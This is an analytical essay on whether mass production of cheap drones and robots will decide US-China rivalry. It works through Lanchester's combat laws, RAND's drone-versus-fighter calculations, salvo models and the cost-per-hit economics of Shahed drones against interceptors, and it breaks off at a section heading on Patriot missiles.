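# Whether the production of cheap robots and drones will decide great-power competition

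## The claim and its premises

Great-power competition is the rivalry between the strongest states over security, wealth and influence, in peace as well as in war. In the 2020s the term refers mainly to the United States and China, with Russia as a weaker third. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, land vehicle or vessel that an operator steers remotely or that steers itself by software. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made small, cheap drones one of the main weapons of a large war. Since then some analysts have argued that the country able to build the most drones and other robots will win the competition of the coming decades, and they usually have China in mind.

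Noah Smith, an American economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, makes the claim most bluntly. His May 2026 essay *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, which the economist Brad DeLong republished with comments, states that "As of today, every military that is not centered around drones is obsolete." Smith argues that drones cost so little that enough of them will overwhelm anything more expensive. A small explosive drone costs $400 to $500, an artillery shell about $4,000 and a modern German tank perhaps $5 million, according to Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, who has an interest in the comparison. China makes nearly all the batteries and electric motors that go into such drones. Smith concedes that China's armed forces, like America's, still centre on aircraft carriers, submarines and hypersonic missiles, but he worries that Chinese industry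 could switch quickly to supplying a drone-based force and American industry could not.

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine Corps officer, makes a more measured case. He wrote the chapter on technology and manufacturing in *Strategic Assessment 2025*, a survey by the National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate school. According to the volume's summary, *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade*, officials, academics and business leaders agree that new technology and modern factories will be "a primary determinant" of how rich and well armed countries are over the next few decades. That finding covers manufacturing in general, but Hammes applied the same thinking to weapons in a 2026 lecture, *The Changing Character of Warfare*. Its slides describe America's existing ships and aircraft as outranged, outnumbered and "unreplaceable", and recommend reducing, slowing or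 stopping purchases of them.

Other writers extend the argument from armies to factories. The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026) argues that the real contest with China will take place through robots that make goods, move supplies and care for the old, as well as robots that fight. An article from The Diplomat, republished on QOSHE, describes robotics as the next arena in which great-power competition "will be decided". Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus, combines the military and industrial arguments in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. Urbanski argues that if machines do most of the fighting, the power that can combine AI with robotics and build the result by the million will win.

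The main sceptic is Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the same institute. In *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), he accepts that small drones have transformed infantry combat but argues that aircraft, warships and advanced missiles would dominate a war between the United States and China.

### The machines

In defence jargon, "exquisite" weapons are very capable, very expensive and few, and "attritable" weapons are cheap enough that their owner can accept losing them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. These categories have no sharp boundaries, and the National Defense University's *A New Arsenal for A New Era* (2025) treats affordable mass and exquisite capability as the two ends of a continuum.

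At the bottom of the scale is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive drone that a pilot flies through its own camera. A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, is larger, flies hundreds of kilometres or more and destroys itself on its target. Sea drones are uncrewed boats and submarines. Uncrewed combat aircraft resemble small jet fighters; the US Air Force wants them to fly alongside its crewed ones. Hammes gives these prices and ranges:

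| Class | Example | Price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | home-built Ukrainian models | $500–1,000 | about 10 km |
| One-way attack drone | LUCAS (United States) | $35,000 | 700 km |
| One-way attack drone | FP-1 (Ukraine) | $55,000 | 1,600 km |
| Sea drone | Magura 7 (Ukraine) | $700,000 | 800 nautical miles (about 1,500 km) |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | XQ-58A Valkyrie (United States) | $3 million | 4,000–5,000 km |
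| Uncrewed combat aircraft | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A (United States) | $25–30 million | 1,200 km |

One of the most expensive aircraft in the table costs as much as tens of thousands of the cheapest drones. Uncrewed machines are not always cheap, though. The MQ-9 Reaper, which American forces used for surveillance and strikes in the Middle East, costs around $30 million, about half the price of a fighter jet, according to the Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a chapter in a book on American deterrence.

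Price depends heavily on what the machine has to do. A drone of the FP-1's price carries a warhead of 60 to 120 kg and may have to survive only modest defences. Bronk expects one-way attack drones with the range and performance for the Pacific to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Comparisons with crewed aircraft also depend on what the analyst counts. Hammes equates the lifetime cost of one F-35A fighter with the price of 700 Valkyries, or $2.1 billion at $3 million apiece. But $2.1 billion is Hammes's figure for owning enough F-35s to be sure that one works. The same slide puts the lifetime cost of a single F-35A at $855 million, which would buy 285 Valkyries.

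Fried (2025) notes in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that both sides in Ukraine increasingly use ground robots. Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies, and thinks the ones that fight will be four-legged robots, aircraft and boats rather than humanoids. A Chinese state-linked firm has already shown a four-legged robot, built for export, that carries four anti-tank missiles.

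Factory robots are typically jointed arms, bolted in place, that weld, lift or assemble, and China has more than two million of them at work. Humanoid robots are much newer. Schmidt and Xu recount in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future* that in February 2026 humanoids from four Chinese companies danced and performed martial arts on the country's most-watched television broadcast. A stage routine is easier than housework, and Urbanski cites a Stanford count in which AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. Four-legged and humanoid robots belong in the same argument as drones because all of them may use the same motors, batteries and sensors. Parts for Western robots cost nearly three times as much as parts for Chinese ones.

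### What "decide" could mean

Writers on this subject use "decide" and similar words for claims of very different strength. In the strong sense, the country that builds the most machines wins whatever advantages its rival has, including better allies, better technology or a richer population. Smith came close to this claim in a late 2024 essay on Noahpinion, arguing that if China could outproduce everyone else, other countries would expect to lose and would mostly give it what it wanted without a fight. Smith made one exception, for nuclear weapons.

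A moderate claim is that production is the largest single factor, though enough other advantages together can outweigh it. Hammes's finding is weaker because it describes technology and manufacturing as "a" primary determinant, which leaves room for others.

The weak claim is that a great power without mass production of cheap machines loses. Smith's 2024 essay also contains this version, arguing that nobody will be able to win a modern war without huge numbers of drones, though drones will not be the only weapon. Mass production is then necessary for victory but not sufficient, so the weak claim doesn't determine which of two countries wins if both have it. In the comments on Smith's later essay, DeLong agrees that an army skilled with drones will wear down one that is not, but finds it unclear what happens when both sides have drones and know how to use them.

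The United States needs more drones than China has if the strong claim is true, but it only needs enough drones if the weak claim alone is true.

### Stockpile and replacement rate

Smith also argues in the 2024 essay that the United States and China would use up most of their munitions in the first weeks of a war with each other. After that, the outcome would depend on who could make more and get them to the battlefield in time.

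Two quantities are at work here. A country's stockpile is the number of weapons it holds on the day a war begins. Its replacement rate is the number it can build and deliver per month during the war. A country with stockpile S and replacement rate r has had S + rt weapons available after t months. Suppose country A begins with the larger stockpile and country B has the higher replacement rate. B's total overtakes A's after

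t = (S_A − S_B) / (r_B − r_A)

months. If A starts with 100,000 drones and builds 10,000 a month, while B starts with 40,000 and builds 30,000 a month, the totals cross after three months. Before then A has had more drones to use. Afterwards B has, and its lead grows by 20,000 every month.

Cheap weapons can be replaced much faster than exquisite ones. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, or roughly 180,000 a month, and OSW (2025), a Polish state research institute, expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, or more than 375,000 a month. Hammes puts production at 13 F-35s a month, shared among some 20 buyers, and one and a half American attack submarines a year. Lockheed made about 600 Patriot interceptor missiles in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. Shortly after the war with Iran began in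 2026, the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 174 ballistic missiles and 689 drones fired at it by Iran.

Iran, by contrast, launched more than 1,000 drones in the first week and could build an estimated 10,000 or so a month, according to Reuters reporting summarised in FlowingData's *Cheap drones allowing war with volume* (2026). With its factories intact, it could have built drones about twice as fast as it fired them. But how fast a country can replace drones in wartime depends on imported parts, electricity and what the enemy can bomb.

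Production would still matter in a short war, because stockpiles come from earlier production. Such a war would favor the country that had built more beforehand over one that was counting on its factories to catch up.

### Seven premises

Spelled out, the argument from cheap machines to victory in the rivalry has seven steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *Cheap machines in large numbers beat a few costly ones.* Part of the evidence is mathematical. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers and quality trade off in combat, and Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, applies Lanchester's laws, along with later equations for exchanges of missiles at sea, to cheap drones. The rest comes from Ukraine. Smith and Hammes both attribute 96 per cent of recent Russian casualties to drones, while Bronk, writing some months earlier,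 gave a figure of up to 70 per cent for some parts of the front.

2. *Defences do not cancel them.* Here the evidence is the price, supply and hit rate of interceptors, guns, jammers and lasers. Fried doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive, given how fast counter-measures are improving. One awkward case is the Ukrainian Sting, a $2,500 drone that hunts other drones, to which Hammes's slides credit 33,000 kills. If cheap interceptors of this sort stop cheap attackers, attack loses its advantage, yet the side with more factories may keep its own.

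3. *This holds in the wars that great powers would fight.* The fighting in Ukraine runs along a land front of more than 600 miles, whereas a war over Taiwan would take place largely at sea and in the air. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in a 2024 study that both sides could make extensive use of drones there, but that distance puts the United States at a significant disadvantage, as CNAS explains, because it needs drones with long range. War games, geography and the ranges in the table above all bear on this step.

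4. *Capacity is uneven and slow to build.* The Chinese company DJI holds 76 per cent of the world market for commercial drones, by the Hoover Institution's figure, and China makes at least 90 per cent of the permanent magnets in drone motors, by Urbanski's. Estimates of what China could produce in an emergency are very loose: Azhnyuk speaks of 4 billion FPV drones, and Urbanski quotes an estimate of nearly a billion armed drones a year. Evidence on speed points both ways. American engineers needed three months to copy the Shahed, according to Hammes, but of 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone initiative, fewer than 3,000 had arrived by mid-2026.

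5. *Wars last long enough for output to count.* The war in Ukraine is in its fifth year. A war between the United States and China might end sooner, through a quick victory or the fear of nuclear escalation. Against that, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, suggests in *The Future of War* that such a war could exhaust both sides' most advanced weapons fairly quickly and leave them dependent on what they could still produce. Hammes ends the 2026 lecture with a list of open questions, and "Production for long wars?" is one of them.

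6. *Factory robots extend the lead to the economy.* China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against little more than 30,000 in the United States. It now makes 57 per cent of its industrial robots at home, as CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* reports, where a decade ago it imported nearly three quarters of them. Installation figures measure effort, so the further evidence needed here is on what the robots add to output, and on whether robots will come to build more robots. China-US Focus carries an essay arguing that whoever controls humanoid production will gain immense advantages, though its author expects networks spanning several countries, rather than single states, to compete for that control.

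7. *Winning on these terms settles the rivalry.* This step carries the argument from battles and factories to the standing of states. Nuclear weapons bear on it, since they may keep a country that is losing a war of production from losing the war. So do alliances, wealth and technology, along with the record of earlier rivalries in which one side had the larger industry.

Someone can reject the military steps and still think that robots will tip the economic balance, or accept that drones now dominate land warfare and doubt everything after the second step. Neither position is enough to support the conclusion that China will win because it builds the most machines.

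## When numbers beat quality

The first premise, that many cheap machines beat a few costly ones, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Lanchester worked out that arithmetic with air combat in mind. He found that the weapon quality needed to make up for smaller numbers depends on how the two sides fight.

### The square law

Suppose that two forces, A and B, can all see and shoot at one another. Let A and B also stand for the number of units each force has left. One of A's units destroys a enemy units per day, and one of B's units destroys b. Then

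dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

where dA/dt means the rate at which A's numbers change. A loses units faster when B has more of them or better ones.

School algebra is enough to get from here to Lanchester's result, as MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows. Cut the battle into short rounds and let a and b be the kills per unit in one round. After a round, A has A − bB units and B has B − aA. Square both numbers, multiply the first square by a and the other by b, and subtract. The terms in 2abAB cancel, which leaves

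a(A − bB)² − b(B − aA)² = (1 − ab)(aA² − bB²)

In a short round, a and b are small fractions and their product is far smaller, so aA² − bB² barely changes from one round to the next. In continuous fighting, it doesn't change at all.

If aA² is larger than bB² at the start, it stays larger, and B runs out of units first. A's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a bigger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more units.

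In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. If green has 100 units, its strength is 3 × 100² = 30,000 and red's is 200² = 40,000, so red wins with 100 units left. In Lanchester's own example, as retold by Thayer Watkins, a machine gunner is worth sixteen riflemen, but it takes 250 gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 that dividing by sixteen would suggest.

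### The linear law

In other fights extra numbers help much less. Lanchester thought of ancient hand-to-hand combat, where each soldier fights one opponent and the spare soldiers on the larger side wait their turn. The modern case is artillery that fires blindly into an area. A shell does more harm if more enemies are standing there, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

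dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Here a and b are much smaller, because they measure the harm one gun does for each enemy unit in the area. Both loss rates contain the product AB, so B loses a units for every b units that A loses, and aA − bB stays constant. Strength is now quality times numbers, rather than quality times numbers squared. It also falls as the enemy spreads out, and MacKay notes that blind fire is half as effective if the enemy covers twice the area.

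Horowitz's precise mass changes which law applies, as well as the price. For most of the twentieth century, unguided shells and bombs were the cheap way to deliver explosives in bulk, and they follow the linear law. Guided drones deliver aimed fire, which follows the square law, because each drone attacks a particular vehicle and, if it destroys that vehicle, the next drone attacks another. Davis attributes the change to the falling price of sensors and computing. A satellite-navigation receiver, for example, costs 0.13 per cent of what the US Army's portable set cost in 1980 and weighs 0.029 per cent as much.

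### The equal-budget test

Suppose a cheap weapon costs 1/c as much as an expensive one and is 1/q as effective, meaning that when equal numbers fight, the cheap side loses q weapons for each one it destroys. A budget that buys N expensive weapons buys cN cheap ones.

Under the square law, the cheap force has a strength of (cN)² and the expensive force has a strength of qN², so the cheap force wins when c > √q. Under the linear law, the strengths are cN and qN, so the cheap force wins only when c > q.

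The two conditions move further apart as the difference in quality between the weapons grows. If the expensive weapon is 100 times as effective, the cheap one must cost less than a tenth as much under the square law and less than a hundredth as much under the linear law.

Some drones pass the test under either law, though aircraft are a harder case. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile buys more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds and every Javelin does (c = 130, q = 10), the drones achieve 13 times as much for the money.

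### RAND's jets and drones

In January 2026 Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the square law to robotic aircraft. Their report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines how AI might affect four contests, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding.

The RAND researchers took their benchmark for quality from 1945, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. The German Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The square root of nine is three, so three Mustangs per jet were enough to cancel the advantage. The researchers think nine to one is probably about the largest edge in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated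 opponent.

In their modern example, 950 simple drones meet 300 superior autonomous fighters that have the same nine-to-one edge. The drones' strength is 950² = 902,500 and the fighters' is 9 × 300² = 810,000. The drones win with about 304 survivors, the square root of the difference. The win is narrow, since with 900 drones both sides would have lost everything. The drones lose 646 machines to destroy 300 fighters, or about 2.2 per fighter rather than nine, because the nine-to-one ratio holds only between equal numbers.

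Whether the cheaper force is also the better buy depends on price. A RAND paper estimates that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58A Valkyrie. With q = 9, the cheap force needs a price ratio above 3 to win under the square law and above 9 to win under the linear law, so 4.7 is enough only under the square law. For the price of 300 expensive fighters, a country could buy 1,410 cheap ones. The cheap force would win with about 1,085 aircraft left under the square law, while the expensive force would win with about 143 left under the linear law.

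The nine comes from aircraft of 1945 and the 4.7 from aircraft of the 2020s, so the calculation is an illustration, not a forecast of how Valkyries would fare against J-20s. It does show how much the result depends on which law applies. At that price, the Valkyrie breaks even against a J-20 that is 22 times as effective under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law.

According to the RAND paper, AI matters mainly because it makes large forces cheaper. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and its owner can store it for years like a missile, testing it occasionally. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total to overcome better weapons, but now it may be able to spend less.

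In this example the cheap aircraft is American and the expensive one is Chinese. The defence website War on the Rocks earlier published an argument that uncrewed machines could give the United States both greater numbers and better technology. Chinese officers are studying the same equation. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, describes a March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, that cites the square law as a reason to build drone swarms. Which country the law favours depends on their production figures.

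### Mixing cheap and expensive

A country can combine cheap and expensive weapons. MacKay derives the strength of a mixed force under the square law as the total effectiveness of its units multiplied by the number of units. In MacKay's example, 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, each tank worth 30 soldiers, have a total effectiveness of 1,600, so their strength is 1,600 × 1,020, or about 1.63 million. People often convert the tanks into an equivalent number of soldiers and square the total, which wrongly gives 2.56 million.

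The same rule gives the strength of three forces that each cost as much as 300 expensive fighters, if the fighters' advantage lies entirely in lethality:

| Force | Strength, square law | Strength, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 300 expensive fighters | 810,000 | 2,700 |
| 1,410 cheap fighters | 1,988,100 | 1,410 |
| 150 expensive and 705 cheap fighters | 1,757,025 | 2,055 |

The mixed force comes second under either law. It has 88 per cent of the all-cheap force's strength under the square law and is much stronger than that force under the linear law. A government that doesn't know which law its next war will follow therefore has a good reason to buy both cheap and expensive aircraft. This also weakens the advice to stop buying expensive aircraft, at least where they cost only 4.7 times as much as cheap ones.

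### Adding the factories

So far both sides have fought with what they had on the first day. Let A's factories deliver P new units a day and B's deliver R:

dA/dt = P − bB

dB/dt = R − aA

Suppose each side starts with 1,000 units, each unit destroys 0.01 enemy units a day (a = b = 0.01), and A builds 12 units a day while B builds 6. At first each side loses 10 units a day, so A grows by 2 a day and B shrinks by 4. The gap then widens faster over time, because A's growing force destroys more units each day and B's shrinking force destroys fewer.

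| Day | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,079 | 869 |
| 60 | 1,202 | 708 |
| 90 | 1,379 | 503 |
| 120 | 1,626 | 234 |
| 141 | 1,849 | 0 |

After a month, B, the weaker producer, still has four fifths as many units as A. B runs out on about day 141, when A has more units than it started with. Over those 141 days, A builds only about 840 more units than B.

There is a quick way to see who wins such a war. Subtract R/a from A's numbers and P/b from B's, and the equations turn back into the plain square law. When both sides have the same quality, k = a = b, this means that the winner is the side with the larger value of

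k × stockpile + daily output

In the example, A's total is 10 + 12 = 22 and B's is 10 + 6 = 16. To draw with A, B would have needed to start with 1,600 units, 60 per cent more than A's stockpile.

The value of k measures how intense the fighting is. The faster the two sides destroy each other's machines, the more the outcome depends on what they built before the war. If each unit destroyed 0.05 enemy units a day instead of 0.01, A would have 50 + 12 = 62, and B could match that by starting with 1,120 units. A stockpile 12 per cent larger would then make up for having half the output.

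If both sides start with almost nothing and B's weapons are q times as effective as A's, A wins when its output is more than √q times B's. Twice the output therefore makes up for weapons that are as little as a quarter as effective.

Under the linear law, sides of equal quality lose the same number of units each day, so A's lead grows by a steady 6 units a day, the difference in output. On day 141 the lead is about 846 units instead of 1,849. B never runs out of units, because its losses fall as its numbers fall, while its factories keep producing.

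These calculations assume that both sets of factories run at a constant rate, that the enemy does not attack them and that every finished machine reaches the front. The PLA Daily article's own case for swarms depends on cost control, mass production and the logistics to keep supplying drones to the units that use them.

### Salvos

Lanchester's equations describe a stream of fire in which thousands of bullets or shells each do a little harm. Missiles arrive in groups, and the defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, wrote a different set of equations for this in the 1990s. Suppose A ships each fire s accurate missiles in one salvo, B ships each stop d missiles, and it takes h hits to put one ship out of action. Then B loses

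(sA − dB) / h

ships, though never fewer than none or more than it has.

Suppose ten ships can each stop 12 missiles and survive one hit but not two. A salvo of 120 missiles puts no ships out of action, 130 puts five out of action, and 140 puts out all ten. Adding 20 missiles, about a sixth more, takes the attacker from destroying nothing to disabling the whole fleet. A country that can fire only 120 wastes them all, so it has a strong reason to want a few more.

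Davis argues that Hughes's salvo equations apply to drones, because drones guide themselves or follow a pilot to the target, do concentrated damage and can be shot down on the way. Hughes set out to show that navies should concentrate on fewer, more capable ships, but his equations supported the opposite conclusion. A weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one if it spreads out and lands the first salvo without reply, so finding the enemy first matters as well as numbers.

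The salvo equations are largely the two laws divided into discrete steps. In *The Salvo Combat Model with Area Fire*, Armstrong finds that salvos of aimed missiles follow the square law, salvos fired into an area behave roughly linearly, and battles in which only one side aims show a mixture of the two. The relative size of the forces matters when both sides aim, while their absolute size matters when both fire into an area.

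For armies, Davis uses both sets of equations. Any large group of soldiers within reach of the enemy's drones attracts attack, so it has to disperse, as Hughes's equations imply. Lanchester's advice to concentrate applies only briefly, when an army is taking or holding a particular objective and has already suppressed the enemy's drones in the area.

### Can everyone fight at once?

The square law assumes that every unit is in range of every enemy and fighting from the first minute. This assumption fails when cheap drones attack a tank. If an FPV drone costs $500 and a modern tank costs $5 million, 10,000 drones cost as much as one tank. Under the square law, the tank would need to be 100 million times as effective as a drone to be worth buying. That is absurd, because 10,000 drones can't attack one tank at the same moment. After the first dozen or so, the rest have to wait, as the ancient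 swordsmen did.

MacKay applies the same idea to a small, superior force facing a larger one. Early on, the superior force has targets everywhere, while most of the larger force cannot get into position to shoot. MacKay changes the equations so that the larger force's kill rate no longer rises with its size. The superior force then wins the early fighting if it would have won under the linear law.

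With RAND's 950 drones and 300 fighters, those equations leave only about 229 drones by the time the fighters are down to 150. If the ordinary square law applies from that point, the fighters win with about 129 surviving. The machines and the nine-to-one edge are the same as before, so the change in how many drones could engage at the start reversed the result.

A clever opponent will try to split a larger force and fight its parts separately. In MacKay's example of 200 reds against 100 better greens, red wins if they all fight together, but green wins with 58 units left if it can fight red's forces in two separate halves. Drones are vulnerable to this tactic when they are spread along a front or launched in waves as they come off the production line. In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, written for RAND, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) studied many small platforms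 against a few large ones, using a game in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. They called for more realistic models.

Simulations can drop the assumption that every unit is in range. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a swarm of drones attacking a valuable target while a second swarm takes off to defend it. Each drone moves about and shoots at the nearest enemy. In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. Only the attackers were instructed to dodge, and they destroyed all the defenders and the target.

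Over many simulated runs, the number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but only as about the 0.6 power of the attackers' advantage in rate of fire. That is much closer to the square law, which implies a power of 0.5, than to the linear law, which implies a power of 1. At a power of 0.6, a ninefold advantage in rate of fire would require about 3.7 times as many defenders, which is still below RAND's price ratio of 4.7.

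Range also mattered, though neither law includes it. For 50 attackers with a range of 6 units, the formula that Clark and colleagues fitted gives about 99 as the number of defenders needed if the defenders fire twice as fast but reach only 4 units. The number falls to about 83 if they have the same firing rate and range as the attackers. Below a critical range, the defenders became almost useless, as if the attackers had been 10 to 100 times as numerous. Longer range also makes a drone more expensive, so adding it changes the price ratio. Clark and colleagues present these results as properties of the simulation, and experiments with real drones have yet to check them.

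Small modelling choices can greatly change how many defenders seem necessary. In the simplest model in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), 21 defenders were enough to stop 50 attackers with longer-ranged weapons. But in that model, destroyed defenders kept steering the attackers away. In two models without this flaw, it took 52 and 65 defenders.

### Finding targets and giving orders

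The square law also assumes that each unit always has a target and never fires at one that is already destroyed. An attacker who has to search for hidden targets finds them more slowly as fewer remain, which pushes the fight towards the linear law.

RAND's own study casts doubt on the idea that AI will make the battlefield transparent. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would hide real forces by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and the timing of movements. Combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly at large scale, so a better computer doesn't guarantee that the searching side will find those forces.

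If they are right about hiding, the square law is a less reliable guide to whether quantity beats quality. Cheap drones that can't find their targets fight under the linear law, where a price ratio of 4.7 is not enough. But decoys are also cheap and numerous, and it is harder to hide from a thousand machines than from a hundred.

What counts as a unit depends on how the drones are commanded. If each drone needs a pilot and each pilot flies one drone at a time, then 100 pilots with 10,000 drones are 100 units with a very large supply of ammunition. Building another 10,000 drones lets them fight for longer, but their strength does not grow with the square of the number of drones. More production increases numbers in Lanchester's sense only if the army also trains more pilots or software does the flying. This is why AI is so important to the RAND argument, and why the PLA Daily article stresses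 interconnected, intelligent systems.

Those Chinese authors also point out that drones do not tire or suffer from stress, but still regard people as essential for judgment, planning and sudden developments. McCauley, a former US intelligence officer, thinks that this reliance on human control could reduce the effect of autonomous swarms. On the American side, Burdette and colleagues say that exploiting AI will be as much an organisational problem as a technical one, and that the advantage might go to whoever manages the change best. They describe their work as a preliminary assessment at an early stage of research. ScienceBlog's title is much more certain, stating that the side with the most expendable robots "will" win the next war.

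### Nobody retreats

In Lanchester's model, the two sides fight until one has nothing left, but real commanders usually stop long before then. In the production example, a general who was behind by 869 to 1,079 after a month would probably pull back, spread out or look for a way to attack the enemy's factories. The model's date of defeat, day 141, assumes that the losing side does none of these things.

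Superior weapons can also weaken an enemy without firing. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, a study of the cheap-mass debate from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, calls this "virtual attrition", meaning the effectiveness an enemy gives up to stay out of danger. If a stealth fighter forces the other side to keep its refuelling aircraft far from the front, that side flies fewer missions although it has lost no aircraft. Lanchester's equations count only destroyed units, so they undervalue such a fighter. But the argument is weaker when the enemy uses attritable machines, because it has little reason to hold them back.

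### The historical record

Numbers don't reliably predict who wins real battles, as they would if the laws described those battles well. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) compares the laws with two sets of historical battles, and the ratio of forces didn't predict success well in either set. One reason is that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, which may follow different laws.

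MacKay reviews attempts to fit Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk and reports that they do not fit very well. One reason is that the square law assumes constant killing in which everyone takes part, and few people keep accurate daily records in such conditions. Where good records exist, they tend to describe separate small engagements.

Other researchers have estimated the exponent from battle data. Suppose strength is quality times numbers to the power α, so that α is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, cited by MacKay, implies an α of about 0.7. At equal budgets, the cheap weapon wins if c > q^(1/α). With q = 9 and α = 0.7, it would have to cost about 23 times less than the expensive one, and RAND's robotic fighter would fail this test by a wide margin. However, the best-fitting values vary enormously from battle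 to battle, and MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

The poor fit is weak evidence that numbers are worthless. Generals choose when to fight, and one with the smaller force will often avoid battle unless better training, surprise or terrain makes up the difference. The smaller side therefore had some other advantage in a disproportionate share of the battles that took place. The battles in these studies were also fought by people, who get tired, frightened and lost, so we can't learn from battles like Kursk whether forces of machines would come closer to Lanchester's assumptions.

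## The cost of attack and the cost of defence

Lanchester's equations assume that both sides shoot at each other, but in much of modern air war one side launches drones and the other tries to shoot them down. The second premise is that shooting them down costs too much to keep up. Its supporters usually begin by comparing two prices. Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* puts the price of a Shahed drone at about $35,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor, a missile that American and Gulf forces have fired at such drones, at about $4 million. An attacker can therefore buy about 114 Shaheds for the price of one Patriot interceptor.

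The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it or loses to it. Dividing an interceptor's price by a drone's ignores the drones that never arrive, the damage that the interceptor prevents, and the defences that can be used more than once. The US Navy fired $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Headlines about that gap can mislead, according to CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*.

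### The price of a hit

An attacker pays for the drones that miss as well as the ones that hit. If each drone costs p and a share s of them reach their targets, one hit costs p/s.

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by Neil Hollenbeck of the US Army War College and five colleagues, estimates what Russia spent per target hit in Ukraine. It uses Ukrainian air force reports on more than 14,700 one-way attack drones launched up to December 2024. About 90 per cent failed to arrive, so at $35,000 each, every hit cost Russia about $350,000. The most cost-effective Russian missile, the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target struck, although nearly 95 per cent got through. On these figures, drones are cheaper per hit as long as more than 3.5 per cent arrive. However, a Kh-22 carries about 20 times as much explosive, so it delivers each kilogram for about a seventh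 of the cost. Shaheds are therefore better value against targets that a 50 kg warhead can break, such as a transformer or a parked aircraft, than against sturdier ones.

The share of drones that get through varies widely. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* puts later hit rates at about 20 per cent, which halves the cost of a hit to $175,000. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that only 5 per cent of drones succeeded in some large, deep raids in late 2025, against 40 to 50 per cent on days when Russia sent 100 to 200. At $35,000 a drone, a hit costs $700,000 at the lower rate and about $80,000 at the higher. Russia also launches cheap decoys, which lower both the apparent hit rate and the average price of what it launches.

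Outsiders don't know the price of a Shahed well either. Horowitz and Kahn give $20,000 to $50,000, the range most reporters use. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, leaked documents put the price Russia paid Iran in 2022 at over $370,000 per drone, or about $193,000 per drone for an order of 6,000, while Ukrainian military intelligence now estimates that the Russian-built version costs around $70,000. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues for a far lower figure. The LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000, and the original ought to cost less because it is simpler and built with Iranian wages. A basic tractor costs about five times as much to make in the United States as in Iran, and the same ratio would put the Shahed at $7,000. An academic in Tehran who asked around got a figure of $4,000. Neither estimate is based on a list of parts,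 and the fall of Iran's currency makes anything built there look cheap in dollars.

| Estimate | Price of one drone | Cost per hit if 10% arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Academic in Tehran | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Comparison with tractors | $7,000 | $70,000 |
| Usual press range | $20,000–50,000 | $200,000–500,000 |
| Russian-built, Ukrainian intelligence | $70,000 | $700,000 |
| Russia's purchases from Iran | $193,000–370,000 | $1.9–3.7 million |

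Much of the spread in these estimates comes from measuring different things. The Kyiv Independent points out that a drone's cost depends on when Russia acquired it and on whether the analyst counts the original price or the replacement price. The replacement price matters more in a contest of production.

### What a Patriot buys

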